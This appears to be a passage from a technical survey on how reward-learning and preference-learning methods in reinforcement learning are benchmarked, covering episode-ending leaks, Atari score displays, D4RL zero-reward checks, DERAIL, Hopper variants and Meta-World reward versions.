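The bias also differs between implementations of the same algorithm. Freire and colleagues ran three implementations of GAIL on the EarlyTerm tasks. Two matched the expert in EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random in EarlyTerm−, while the third did the reverse. Someone who tested them only on Hopper might conclude that the third was a worse implementation. Testing on both EarlyTerm tasks prevents this mistake, because a learner with a fixed bias towards positive or negative rewards passes one and fails the other.

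Kostrikov and colleagues correct the bias by treating the end of an episode as a separate state, in which the agent remains forever, and letting the discriminator learn a reward for it. Most implementations implicitly set this reward to zero. If the expert finishes quickly, the end state is typical of the expert and gets a high reward, so the agent no longer gains by prolonging the episode. They tested this with a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block in as few steps as possible. With the positive formula and no correction, the agent failed completely despite 600 human demonstrations, while the corrected version quickly learned to imitate them.

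The maintainers of the imitation library object that, even with this correction, the end of an episode still gives away information about the goal. The correction only lets every algorithm use that information equally well. They recommend fixed-length episodes instead, and by default their library stops with an error if someone trains GAIL, AIRL or a preference learner on episodes of varying length. They accept exceptions where the ending gives away only a small part of a hard task, but want researchers to disclose the rule for ending episodes. For example, ending an episode when a robot falls over reveals little about how to solve a Rubik's cube.

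### Fixed-length environments

Several of the same researchers built a suite of environments without these leaks, described in *seals User Guide* (Gleave, Freire and colleagues, 2020). The suite contains small diagnostic tasks and "renovated" versions of standard benchmarks. The renovated versions omit sources of information about the reward, such as episode endings and visible scores. Their observations also include everything needed to compute the true reward, since a reward model cannot learn to reward something it never receives as input.

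The seals code has two ways to hide the end of an episode. One restarts the environment immediately without signalling the end to the agent. The other keeps the episode running but ignores the agent's actions and repeats a single observation, by default the last one. The choice affects how much a failure changes the agent's total reward. After a restart, a fallen robot is standing again one step later. If the last observation repeats, the robot collects whatever reward the model assigns to lying on the ground until time runs out, so a small error in that value can add up over hundreds of steps.

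Fixed-length episodes can still leak information about the reward. The Atari games in seals have fixed-length episodes, but most still show the score, according to the package description, *Suite of Environments for Algorithms that Learn Specifications*. The code includes a tool that covers chosen rectangles of the screen, but researchers have to apply it themselves.

### Reading the score from the screen

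A reward model for Atari takes the screen as its input, so it could use the visible score to predict reward. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, tested whether reward models use the score. They trained models to predict the true reward from a game's four latest images, then blurred one part of the screen at a time to see where blurring changed the prediction most.

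In Seaquest, the score display was the most important region. Any change in the digits meant that the agent had just earned a reward, so the model didn't need to read them. In Breakout, the model followed the ball instead, because the game updates the score display one step after it gives the reward, too late to help the model. When Michaud and colleagues removed the score from the screen, the Seaquest model's predictions became much noisier, while the Breakout model's stayed the same.

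Michaud and colleagues recommend hiding the score in every Atari test of reward learning. Christiano and colleagues had already done so in all seven of their games, and also covered the count of enemy ships in Beam Rider and the speedometer in Enduro. The evidence that a visible score does harm is indirect, however. Michaud and colleagues fitted their models to the exact reward at every step, which makes the link between score and reward much easier to find than from a few thousand comparisons of clips. An agent trained on the noisy Seaquest reward also did roughly as well as one trained on the true reward.

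The same study describes a simpler case in which an agent succeeds with the wrong reward. In a small grid, the agent received a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square and 0 otherwise. The agent covers the square when it arrives, so the reward model learned to output 1 whenever no goal was visible. It gave almost the same output when Michaud and colleagues deleted the goal from the image. With a second goal in the grid, the model's outputs were wrong nearly everywhere, but an agent trained on them still did as well as one trained on the true reward, because reaching a goal was still the best option. Testing in the original grid would not reveal how badly the learned reward could fail elsewhere. Michaud and colleagues note that if the grid contained an object that destroyed the goals, the agent would head for that object.

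### Offline datasets that don't need a reward

In offline reinforcement learning, the fixed dataset can also reveal the goal. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) tested how often this happens in D4RL, the most widely used collection of offline datasets. They replaced every reward in a dataset with zero or with the dataset's average reward, then trained agents as usual.

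They measured how much performance suffers with a degradation percentage. If $T$ is the score with the true reward, $A$ the score with the average reward, $Z$ the score with zero reward and $N$ the score of a policy that acts at random, then

$$\text{degradation} = \frac{\max\big(T - \max(A, Z, N),\, 0\big)}{T - \min(A, Z, N)} \times 100\%.$$

The numerator is the score with the true reward minus the score with the best alternative, and the denominator is the score with the true reward minus the score with the worst alternative. A dataset with zero degradation cannot show whether a method has learned the reward, because a method that learned nothing would have scored just as well.

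The table gives their results for advantage-weighted regression (AWR), one of four algorithms they tested. The results are averaged over three seeds and sorted from highest degradation to lowest. In the names of the robot datasets, "random" means the data came from an untrained policy, "medium" from a partly trained one and "expert" from a fully trained one, while "replay" data contain everything an agent did during training.

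| Dataset | Degradation (%) | Random policy | Zero reward | Average reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D-Umaze | 87.3 | 49.5 | 55.0 | 56.5 | 104.4 |
| Maze2D-Medium | 86.3 | 44.8 | 34.5 | 30.5 | 134.6 |
| Flow-Merge-random | 57.7 | 117.0 | 85.6 | 85.2 | 160.3 |
| Kitchen-Complete | 25.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| HalfCheetah-random | 20.0 | −285.8 | −48.3 | −49.4 | 11.0 |
| Kitchen-Mixed | 16.7 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
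| HalfCheetah-medium-expert | 11.4 | −285.8 | 560.5 | 401.7 | 669.9 |
| HalfCheetah-medium-replay | 4.6 | −285.8 | 3,830.2 | 3,934.7 | 4,138.2 |
| HalfCheetah-medium | 2.5 | −285.8 | 3,898.3 | 3,984.4 | 4,096.0 |
| Hopper-medium-expert | 1.2 | 18.3 | 587.3 | 615.8 | 623.0 |
| Flow-Ring-random | 0.3 | −166.2 | −44.3 | −42.9 | −42.5 |
| HalfCheetah-expert | 0.0 | −285.8 | 493.1 | 511.1 | 467.8 |
| Hopper-expert | 0.0 | 18.3 | 427.6 | 617.2 | 571.7 |
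| Hopper-medium | 0.0 | 18.3 | 963.6 | 1,192.8 | 1,152.1 |
| Hopper-medium-replay | 0.0 | 18.3 | 954.6 | 1,127.4 | 1,045.6 |
| Hopper-random | 0.0 | 18.3 | 29.1 | 129.8 | 123.3 |
| Kitchen-Partial | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

In Maze2D-Umaze, a ball has to reach a fixed target in a small maze. The true reward gives a score of 104.4 and the best trivial reward 56.5, so the degradation is $(104.4 - 56.5)/(104.4 - 49.5) = 47.9/54.9 \approx 87.3\%$. In Hopper-medium, the true reward gives a score of 1,152.1 and the average reward 1,192.8. The difference is negative, so the degradation is zero.

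Shin and colleagues set a threshold of 20% and kept five of the 17 datasets: the two mazes, Flow-Merge (a traffic simulation), HalfCheetah-random and Kitchen-Complete. The last two are doubtful because HalfCheetah-random is exactly at the threshold and the Kitchen scores have only one decimal place. Rounding could explain the 25% for Kitchen-Complete, but not the 16.7% for Kitchen-Mixed, where training on the average reward clearly scores higher than training on the true reward, so the formula should give zero.

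Shin and colleagues conclude that trivial rewards often lead to expert performance on expert data. Their table supports only the weaker claim that the reward makes no difference on that data. On HalfCheetah-expert, AWR did badly with every reward, scoring 468 even with the true reward, compared with 4,096 on the medium data.

The check changes how to read a reward learning result. Shin and colleagues also trained agents on rewards learned from a scripted teacher's comparisons, and rescaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the true reward gets 100. On that scale, the best trivial reward in Maze2D-Umaze gets about 13, while their best method got 93.5 from 10 to 15 comparisons. In Hopper-medium, their five methods of choosing comparisons scored between 89 and 94, but the constant average reward gets about 104, so those scores are less impressive than the Maze2D result.

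### Why offline agents copy the data

An offline agent cannot test an action that the dataset doesn't contain, so it has no way to correct a mistaken belief that the action is good. Offline algorithms therefore keep the agent close to the recorded behaviour. AWR does this by imitating the recorded actions, with more weight on those that turned out better than usual. The weight on action $a$ in state $s$ is

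$$w(s,a) = \exp\!\left(\frac{R(s,a) - V(s)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $R(s,a)$ is the return that followed in the data, $V(s)$ is the average return from that state, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the weights differ. If all rewards are zero, then $R$ and $V$ are zero too, and every action has weight $e^0 = 1$. The agent then imitates all the recorded actions equally, which is behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation. When the data come from a competent policy, the copy is competent too.

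A nonzero constant reward can do better than cloning if episodes vary in length. Suppose the reward is +1 per step, and two recordings in the data pass through the same state. The robot stays up for another 300 steps in one and falls after 100 in the other. The returns are 300 and 100, averaging 200, so with $\beta = 100$ the weights are $e^{1} \approx 2.7$ and $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$. The agent imitates the longer recording about seven times as strongly, so it can again learn the goal from when episodes end.

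The Hopper scores fit this explanation. Hopper episodes end when the robot falls, and the average reward scored higher than zero reward in all five Hopper datasets, with 129.8 against 29.1 in Hopper-random. HalfCheetah episodes have a fixed length, and neither trivial reward was consistently ahead there.

Copying cannot explain every high score, though. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained several offline algorithms on dozens of D4RL and Meta-World datasets with three kinds of wrong reward: zero, random numbers between 0 and 1, and the true reward with its sign reversed. In Hopper, the agents often did much better than both behavioural cloning and the policy that produced the data, and some beat agents trained on the true reward. The agents trained on wrong rewards also stayed upright for longer, although none of those rewards encouraged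 this.

Li and colleagues trace the effect to pessimism, the assumption built into many offline algorithms that anything outside the data is bad. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, the reversed reward is −0.5 at every recorded step, and $\gamma = 0.99$. Staying within the recorded situations forever is worth $-0.5/(1-0.99) = -50$. Leaving them is worth $-1/(1-0.99) = -100$ if the algorithm assigns the minimum reward to every step outside them. The agent therefore stays where it has data, even though its reward there is always negative. Li and colleagues call this a survival instinct. Unlike cloning, pessimism takes later consequences into account, so the agent avoids a familiar action that would eventually lead it somewhere unfamiliar.

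An agent that stays within the data behaves well only if the data favour good behaviour. They often do, because people stop recording after a failure. Li and colleagues demonstrate this in a grid with a key to reach and lava to avoid. The recordings that touched lava stopped early, and those that reached the key went on longest. A pessimistic agent reached the key with each of the three wrong rewards, while behavioural cloning failed. They also prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm does well if either the reward is right or the data have this favourable bias. We therefore can't tell from a high score which of the two was responsible. If the data favour behaviour the user doesn't want, even the correct reward may not produce the right behaviour.

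Both studies imply that reward learning needs varied data. The two maze datasets, which pass the check most clearly, contain journeys to random locations, so an agent that copies them won't head for any particular target. Random data are not always enough, since Flow-Ring-random and Hopper-random both fail the check.

Shin and colleagues therefore also designed tasks that an agent could not solve by copying the data, because the data never show the desired behaviour for long. In one, they recorded a cart and pole moving at random for 200 steps at a time, and let the pole swing freely below the cart. From preferences, the agent learned to keep the pole balanced for 111 of 200 steps, compared with 23 in the data, and to spin it anticlockwise for 190 steps, compared with 72. In another, an agent learned to circle a maze anticlockwise although no recording contained a full circuit. Six volunteers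 then successfully taught the same behaviour with their own comparisons.

### Recent work on the failing datasets

Researchers still compare reward models on datasets that fail this check. *PrefMoE* (2026), which combines several reward models to handle disagreement between crowdworkers, compares four reward models on the medium-expert and medium-replay datasets for HalfCheetah, Hopper and another walking robot, Walker2D. It includes no agent trained on zero or constant reward. Shin and colleagues measured degradations of 0% to 11.4% for the four HalfCheetah and Hopper datasets and did not test Walker2D.

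The rewards clearly affected PrefMoE's results. On Hopper-medium-replay, a standard reward model scored 27.5 and PrefMoE scored 85.8, on a scale where an expert scores about 100. A bad reward can therefore do harm, but a constant reward might also have scored 85. Shin and colleagues found no degradation on that dataset, but their table is for AWR and PrefMoE used implicit Q-learning (IQL), so the figure may not carry over. Li and colleagues included IQL in their experiments and saw the same robustness to wrong rewards.

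On Walker2D's medium-expert data, PrefMoE scored higher than an agent trained on the true reward. The study suggests that models learned from preferences may capture something about good behaviour that the programmed reward misses. That is possible, but a constant reward also beat the true one in four of the five Hopper datasets, so PrefMoE's high score may not depend on what it learned from preferences. Li and colleagues recommend training on wrong rewards as a routine part of offline evaluation, and one such run per dataset would help to distinguish between these explanations.

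### Testing one skill at a time

DERAIL takes a different approach from repairing existing benchmarks. Freire and colleagues compare its tasks to unit tests in software, which check one part of a program at a time. Each task is small and isolates one skill or one common mistake, so a failure points to its cause. Besides the EarlyTerm pair, the suite has eight tasks:

| Task | What the agent must do | Skill tested | Main result |
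|---|---|---|---|
| RiskyPath | Take a safe path, not a shortcut with a 50% chance of a −100 reward | Allowing for chance | An older method, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, does badly; its corrected version does well |
| NoisyObs | Find the centre of a grid when 20 of 22 inputs are noise | Ignoring noise | Behavioural cloning is nearly optimal |
| Branching | Make ten correct choices in a row | Exploration | The preference learner trails methods that use demonstrations |
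| Parabola | Trace a random curve | Continuous control | Most methods do well; behavioural cloning is close to random |
| LargestSum | Pick the half of a list of 50 numbers with the larger sum | Handling many inputs | Behavioural cloning matches the expert; most others fall short |
| InitShift | Start somewhere the expert never went | Coping with a changed start | Only the preference learner succeeds |
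| ProcGoal | Walk to a random goal in a large grid | Generalising to new positions | Behavioural cloning matches the expert; most others do reasonably well |
| Sort | Sort four numbers by swapping them | Learning a procedure | A preference learner does best; behavioural cloning scores nothing |

Freire and colleagues ran each algorithm with 15 seeds for 500,000 steps, and a scripted teacher answered the comparisons. No method did well on every task. In InitShift, for example, the expert always turns right because that leads to the best reward from its starting point, so several methods learned to reward right turns. The learner starts elsewhere and needs to turn left, so these methods did worse than random. The preference learner avoided this problem because it compared its own attempts from the new starting point.

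Branching reverses the advantage. Each of the ten choices has two options, so a random policy finds the goal once in $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ attempts, or about 49 times during training. A learner with demonstrations can follow the expert's path, but the preference learner has to find the goal several times before its reward model changes much. These two results match, on a small scale, what Atari researchers found with Montezuma's Revenge, where comparisons alone made no progress. Here, however, exploration is the only possible cause.

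Results for the preference learner also varied widely between seeds. Freire and colleagues think the method can perpetuate its own errors. When the agent first reaches a good state, the reward model has not been trained on it and gives it an arbitrary value, probably lower than that of a decent state already in its training data. Training then steers the agent away from the new state, so the teacher never compares clips of it and the error persists.

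They tried three remedies: slowing down the agent's learning, taking a random action 10% of the time while collecting clips, and adding a bonus for states that rarely appear in comparisons. All three raised scores in Branching, though slower learning helped only a little. Random actions worked best overall, with scores similar to or better than the original in every task. The bonus also helped in LargestSum but did badly in Parabola and ProcGoal, probably because those tasks have so many states that the agent never stopped exploring.

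DERAIL is a limited guide to larger problems. Freire and colleagues used mostly default settings, so some algorithms might do better with tuning, and a method that can sort four numbers may still fail at Seaquest. They offer the suite as a complement to realistic benchmarks because it can isolate a sign error or weak exploration from the other factors that affect a score.

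## What do the simulated robot tasks measure?

Hopper and HalfCheetah are among the simulated robots that preference researchers have used alongside Atari since 2017. The robots run in MuJoCo and come in three suites: the locomotion tasks of OpenAI's Gym toolkit, the DeepMind Control Suite and Meta-World. B-Pref, a benchmark of scripted teachers, takes its tasks from the last two. The agent usually receives a list of numbers, such as joint angles and speeds, and outputs another, such as the force for each motor. Training takes less compute than in Atari because the agent doesn't have to learn to interpret images.

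The tasks have names like "hop" and "open the door", but the true reward is a formula that often measures something slightly different.

### Two Hoppers

Gym's Hopper is a flat, one-legged figure with a torso, a thigh, a leg and a foot. The agent sets the torque on the three hinges between them. Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024), in *Can we hop in general?*, describe a true reward with three terms, which we can write as

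$$r_t = \underbrace{b}_{\text{staying upright}} + \underbrace{w\,v_t}_{\text{moving forward}} - \underbrace{c\,\lVert a_t\rVert^2}_{\text{effort}}.$$

Here $b$ is the bonus of 1 for each upright step, $v_t$ is the robot's forward speed, $a_t$ is the list of torques, and $w$ and $c$ are fixed weights, with $c$ small. The formula has no term for hopping, so a robot that shuffled forward at the same speed with the same effort would get the same reward.

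The DeepMind Control Suite has its own Hopper, with an extra joint in the torso. Its reward at each step is between 0 and 1, and every episode lasts 1,000 steps, so the highest possible return is 1,000 and a score of 500 is half the maximum. A fallen robot earns no reward, and the episode continues to the end. This removes the hint that an early ending would give, but also makes the reward sparser.

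Voelcker and colleagues trained the same algorithms on both versions, with 30 random seeds. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that learns directly from experience, solved the Gym version but struggled with the DeepMind version. MBPO and ALM, which also learn a model of the environment, matched or beat SAC in the Gym version but earned no reward in the DeepMind version. A researcher who tested only one version would therefore favour the model-based methods in Gym but SAC in DeepMind.

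The rule that ends an episode after a fall cannot explain most of the reversal. In a third version the study tested, Gym's Hopper without that rule, MBPO got worse, but SAC and ALM scored about the same as before. The remaining possible explanations are the extra joint, the different reward and the algorithms' settings, which came from earlier work on Gym. Moderate tuning did not make MBPO or ALM perform well. But TD-MPC2, another model-based method, does well on the DeepMind Hopper, so the result doesn't show that model-based learning fails there in general.

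Early endings mattered more for DIAYN, an algorithm that uses no reward and is designed to produce behaviours that a classifier can tell apart. Its creators had reported a variety of moving skills in Gym. In the DeepMind version, Voelcker and colleagues mostly got still poses, which the robot reached within the first 50 to 100 steps and then held. A classifier can easily recognise a robot lying in an odd position, and in Gym the fall would have ended the episode.

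None of these agents learned from preferences, but the result matters for reward learning because many preference methods use an algorithm such as SAC to train an agent on the learned reward. If SAC performs poorly on a hopping task even with the true reward, a preference method's low score on that task is weak evidence against its reward model.

### Meta-World's robot arm

Meta-World has 50 tasks for a single robot arm, including opening a drawer, pressing a button and inserting a peg. All of them share one format, which *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) describes. The agent's action is four numbers, three to move the hand and one to control the gripper. The observation is 39 numbers. Eighteen give the hand's current position (3), how far the gripper is open (1), and the position and orientation of up to two objects (14). Another 18 give the same information for the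 previous step, and the last three give the position of the goal. An episode lasts a fixed number of steps, and the usual score is the success rate, the share of episodes in which the arm completes the task.

The agent does not train on success, however. It trains on a reward that pays for partial progress. In the current design, each reward combines several constraints, such as "the gripper holds the object". Each constraint has a value between 0 and 1 that rises as the arm comes closer to satisfying it. Reduced to two constraints, a reward for picking up an object and placing it at a goal would be

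$$r_t = 10 \times \frac{g_t\,p_t}{g_t + p_t - g_t\,p_t},$$

where $g_t$ measures how nearly the gripper holds the object and $p_t$ how near the object is to the goal. The fraction is the Hamacher product, a smooth version of "and" that stays low if either value is low. If both values are 0.1, the arm earns 0.5 per step. A good grip far from the goal ($g_t = 0.9$, $p_t = 0.1$) earns 1.0, and the same grip halfway there ($p_t = 0.5$) earns 4.7. When both constraints hold, it earns the maximum of 10. The real functions include more constraints, which vary from task to task.

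### What a dense reward passes on to the labels

A reward is dense if the agent receives it on nearly every step. Suppose a scripted teacher compares two 50-step clips, one where the arm holds the object halfway to the goal and one where it holds the object near the start. By the formula above, their returns are about 237 and 49, so the teacher prefers the first. If the reward were given only for success, both clips would return zero and the teacher would rate them equal. For this reason, the agent learned nothing from most comparisons in Montezuma's Revenge.

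A dense reward also contains its designers' knowledge of how to do the task. When Meta-World's designers found a task too hard to learn, they could add constraints to its reward until PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, learned it reliably. A scripted teacher that ranks clips by this reward passes that knowledge on to the reward model. People use preference learning to avoid this kind of reward engineering, so success with a scripted teacher in Meta-World is weak evidence that preference learning will work on tasks without such a reward.

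Some teachers give even more help. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, scored a clip of $k$ steps by how well an expert could do afterwards:

$$\text{score}(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{k-1}\gamma^t r_t + \gamma^k V^*(s_k) - V^*(s_0).$$

$V^*(s)$ is the discounted return that an expert policy would collect from state $s$ onwards. If the arm moves towards a drawer handle and $V^*$ rises from 800 to 900, the clip gains about 100 points, even if the arm has earned no reward yet. This score is the negative of the clip's regret, the amount lost by not acting like the expert. To compute it, Hejna and colleagues first had to train an expert to 100% success on each task. Earlier research supports this choice because it found that regret describes human preferences better than summed reward does, although the people in that research did not have an exact value for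 every state.

AntMaze, in which a four-legged robot must navigate a maze, gives a reward only at the goal. In *PrefMoE*, a reward model that evaluated each step separately scored 6.4 in the large maze, while two models that processed whole sequences scored 36.8 and 44.8. The per-step model averaged 60.7 on the locomotion tasks, which have dense rewards. Crowdworkers supplied the labels for both sets of tasks, so the comparison doesn't directly test scripted preferences, but it suggests that methods developed on tasks with dense rewards may not carry over to tasks with sparse ones.

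### When return and success rate disagree

*PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) reports both measures for the policies that produced its recordings. These policies are checkpoints from one training run.

| Task | Training steps | Return | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window Close | 70,000 | 669 | 48% |
| Window Close | 80,000 | 906 | 14% |
| Window Close | 120,000 | 1,524 | 99% |
| Drawer Open | 210,000 | 1,279 | 8% |
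| Drawer Open | 350,000 | 1,786 | 91% |
| Lever Pull | 640,000 | 720 | 80% |

Between 70,000 and 80,000 steps, the Window Close agent's return rose by a third while its success rate fell by more than two thirds. Success depends on reaching a threshold, while the return adds up partial credit over the whole episode. An arm that quickly pushes the window almost shut and then stops could therefore earn a higher return than one that closes it fully near the end. In Drawer Open, the weakest policy earned 72% of the best policy's return but hardly ever opened the drawer far enough to succeed.

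Returns from different tasks are not comparable either. The best Lever Pull policy succeeded ten times as often as the weakest Drawer Open policy, but its return was only a little more than half as high.

This complicates the hidden-reward test, because a teacher that ranks clips by return would tend to favour the Window Close policy that succeeds 14% of the time over the one that succeeds 48% of the time. An agent could then learn the teacher's reward accurately but score lower on success rate, which the study reports. In most tasks, return and success rate agree well enough once an agent is good. PPO reaches a success rate of about 90% in at least 45 of the 50 tasks when it trains on the current rewards. The choice of measure is most likely to matter when comparing mediocre agents, and most agents trained with few labels are mediocre.

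### Two reward functions under one name

At some point, Meta-World's maintainers replaced its original rewards with a different set without documenting the change, and researchers kept comparing scores from before and after. McLean and colleagues call the two sets V1 and V2.

The designers of V1 wrote one reward for a pick-and-place task and adapted it to the others by removing steps. It leads the arm through a fixed routine:

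1. Open the gripper above the object.
2. Lower it to the object.
3. Close it.
4. Lift the object high enough to clear any wall.
5. Move above the goal.
6. Lower the object.

For some tasks, an agent could optimise the resulting reward and still never reach a high success rate. V1 also depends on whether the gripper closed at an earlier step. A reward model that receives only the current observation and action cannot reproduce that dependence, which makes V1 awkward for reward learning; V2 does not have this problem.

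The scales differ even more. In the pick-and-place task, the V1 reward runs from slightly below zero to about 1,200 per step, while the V2 reward runs from 0 to 10. McLean and colleagues measured the effect by rerunning several multi-task methods, which train one agent on many tasks at once, with both sets of rewards and ten seeds. The table gives the success rates of two of these methods on MT10, a set of ten tasks.

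| Method | Published score | Rerun on V1 | Rerun on V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 71.8 (on V1) | 71.4 | 84.9 |
| MOORE | 88.7 (on V2) | 61.4 | 83.2 |

In the published comparison, MOORE led Soft Modularization by 17 points. When both methods use the same rewards, Soft Modularization leads by 10 points on V1 and just under 2 on V2, so the published lead came mainly from the change in rewards. On all 50 tasks, MOORE's published lead was 12 points, but the V2 reruns give 65.8 for Soft Modularization and 65.3 for MOORE. This larger comparison is less certain because a second table in the same paper lists MOORE at 72.0.

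Every multi-task method did better on V2. These methods use one network to predict future returns for all tasks, so a task whose rewards are a hundred times larger than another's can dominate the prediction error. McLean and colleagues plotted this error for one method, and it was much lower on V2.

Meta-learning, in which an agent practises on some tasks so that it can adapt quickly to new ones, was less sensitive. One method, MAML, scored about the same on V1 and V2, but another, RL², did much worse on V1, probably because it takes past rewards as input and V1's rewards are very large.

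The repaired benchmark lets users choose either set of rewards, so they can still reproduce old results. McLean and colleagues also ask researchers to state which version they used and to run rival methods themselves instead of copying published scores. Researchers need to state the version carefully, because the new environments have names such as "reach-v3" although there are only two sets of rewards.

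They did not test preference learning, but we can work out part of the effect. An error-free scripted teacher labels each pair of clips only by which return is higher, so multiplying every reward by 100 would not change any labels. Scale would affect a teacher that follows the Bradley-Terry formula, because it would often mislabel pairs whose returns differ by 1 and almost never mislabel pairs whose returns differ by 100. V1 and V2 also reward different movements, so they can rank the same pair of clips differently. V1 rewards the arm for lifting an object over a wall, whereas V2's designers tried to avoid rewarding particular motions.

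### How preference researchers change the tasks

Meta-World was built for meta-learning, where the agent is supposed to discover the goal itself, so by default the observation omits the goal's position. Some earlier preference studies kept this default while moving the goal between episodes. The same observation and action could then earn a high reward in one episode and a low one in the next, so no reward model could fit the labels, however many it was given.

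Hejna and colleagues therefore changed the tasks. They moved the goal at random but showed it to the agent. They also varied the arm's starting position, which makes the recordings more varied and the policies more robust. And they removed the arm's previous position and gripper opening from the observation, so that it would come closer to describing a single state. They considered these changes necessary for good regret-based labels, but the resulting tasks differ from the ones other groups call by the same names.

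Their method, CPL, trains the policy directly, without a reward model, by making the actions in preferred clips more likely than those in rejected ones. They compared it with P-IQL, which fits a reward model and then trains an agent on it with implicit Q-learning. With 10,000 comparisons per task, CPL beat the earlier methods in five of six tasks.

Taranovic and colleagues reused the modified tasks, the CPL code and its recommended settings, but with at most 500 comparisons. CPL no longer had a clear advantage over P-IQL on the five tasks that appear in both studies. It led in Button Press (87% to 77%) and Drawer Open (79% to 71%), trailed in Door Open (71% to 83%) and Plate Slide (65% to 74%), and tied in Sweep Into.

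The number of labels is one likely reason, and the recordings are another. Hejna and colleagues recorded one half-trained policy per task and added random noise to its actions, so good and bad moves alternate within a clip. Taranovic and colleagues recorded four policies of increasing skill, so a clip tends to be good or bad throughout. Their method, PAWS, suits such data because it imitates whole clips, giving more weight to those it rates higher. With 500 labels, it succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 63% to 67% for versions that weighted each action separately. They argue that their recordings are closer to what operators of different skill would produce, which seems right, but concede that weighting single actions would probably work better on the noisier kind of data.

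The label counts also need attention. Hejna and colleagues ran a "dense" condition with only 2,500 clips, in which the teacher compared every clip with every other. That makes $2{,}500 \times 2{,}499/2$, or about 3.1 million comparisons. At the Atari labellers' rate of 750 an hour, a person would need more than 4,000 hours to answer them all. With an efficient sorting method, the person could get the same ranking in about 38 hours.

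Both studies test each agent on 25 episodes at regular intervals, average the results over eight neighbouring tests and over seeds, and report the highest point of the resulting learning curve. The averaging removes much of the luck, but picking the peak still overstates the true success rate. The same objection applies to reporting the best saved policy in Atari.

### Which numbers can be compared?

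Hopper scores can be on any of four scales. In Gym, the expert in the imitation experiments described earlier scored about 3,000. In the DeepMind version, scores cannot exceed 1,000. Papers that use the D4RL datasets rescale scores so that an expert gets about 100. Taranovic and colleagues cut episodes to 250 steps and stopped them from ending early, so their best recorded policy scored 788.

Four papers from 2026 use very different set-ups. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) first let the agent learn how its environment works from recordings without rewards, then use the preferences to decide what it should do.

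| Paper | Main robot tasks | Comparisons per task | Recordings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PAWS* | 10 Meta-World, 4 locomotion | 50 or 500 | Four policies of increasing skill | Success rate; return for locomotion |
| Yang and colleagues | 16 DeepMind Control | 2,000 | Exploration without a reward | Return, at most 1,000 |
| *OPRIDE* | 10 Meta-World, 6 AntMaze | 10 | Mostly low-quality behaviour in Meta-World | Rescaled return |
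| *PrefMoE* | 6 locomotion, 5 Meta-World, 2 AntMaze | 2,000 for locomotion | D4RL for locomotion | Rescaled return; success rate for Meta-World |

*PAWS*, *OPRIDE* and *PrefMoE* all include Sweep Into, in which the arm sweeps an object into an opening. They report 74, 71.6 and 64.5 respectively, but these scores aren't comparable. *OPRIDE*'s score can't be a percentage of successful episodes, because the paper reports 102.2 on the same scale for another task. The other two are success rates on different recordings, one with labels from an expert policy and the other with labels from ten people.

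Scores can differ widely between papers even when the dataset and basic method are the same. In the CPL study, P-IQL scored 60.2 on Hopper-medium-replay with 500 human labels. The per-step reward model in *PrefMoE*, also used with implicit Q-learning, scored the 27.5 mentioned earlier on the same dataset. This 32.7-point gap is much larger than *PrefMoE*'s lead of about 7 points over the next best method on that dataset.

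A method that ignores the labels can show how much the recordings matter. Taranovic and colleagues repeated two tasks with 50 comparisons from each of ten people. In Button Press, the success rate of the simpler version of PAWS fell from 82% with scripted labels to 56% with human labels, while in Door Open it rose from 65% to 86%. Behavioural cloning, which doesn't use the labels, also fell in Button Press, from 69% to 45%, and rose in Door Open, from 48% to 74%. Most of the change therefore probably comes from the clips used in each experiment.

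*OPRIDE* includes the zero-reward check described in the previous section. In Push, an agent trained with zero reward scored 57.5, and *OPRIDE*, with ten comparisons, scored 59.1. Two rival preference methods scored 10.6 and 16.7, so their learned rewards were much worse than no reward. In Sweep, zero reward scored 29.0 and *OPRIDE* scored 78.5, which is good evidence that it learned from its few labels.

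Yang and colleagues avoided D4RL's locomotion data because agents can do well on it with a wrong reward. Their scores are easier to interpret because the maximum is fixed. Their method's 962 in Walker Walk is close to perfect, while the best rival preference method got about 220. Scores still depend on the choice of recordings. In a task where a point must reach one corner of a square, the same method scored 927 for the top left corner and 6 for the bottom right, which the point rarely reaches in the recordings.

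The safest comparisons are between methods in the same table of the same paper, but a few also hold across papers. *PrefMoE* took its locomotion labels from the public collection by Yuan and colleagues, so other methods trained on those labels and recordings, with the same offline algorithm, should be comparable. Yang and colleagues ran a second experiment to match earlier work on agents that receive true rewards only at the end. The earlier agents had received true rewards for 10,000 steps, so Yang and colleagues drew their 2,000 comparisons from the same number of recorded steps. They copied most of the earlier agents' scores from a single paper. In the four tasks with a four-legged robot, their method averaged 826 and the best of the earlier agents averaged 619. However, changing the pool of clips lowered their own method's score on Walker Walk from 962 to 787, even though both experiments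 used 2,000 comparisons.

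## Do learned rewards hold in new game levels and new traffic?

In almost every experiment described so far, researchers tested the agent in the environment where it had trained. A model that rewards the wrong thing can pass such a test if the wrong thing always appears with the right one. The grid-world model that rewarded the absence of a visible goal passed for this reason. In procedurally generated games and driving simulators, researchers can separate the right thing from the wrong one by having the program generate different levels or traffic for the test.

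### Procgen and the number of training levels

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a suite of 16 games in which a program builds each level from a seed, and a new seed gives a new level. The program decides the layout, the artwork, and when and where enemies appear. In CoinRun, the player runs and jumps from the left end of a level to a coin at the right end, past saws, monsters and chasms. In Maze, a mouse looks for cheese, and in Heist, the player collects coloured keys to unlock the way to a gem. The agent sees a 64 by 64 pixel colour image and chooses from 15 actions.

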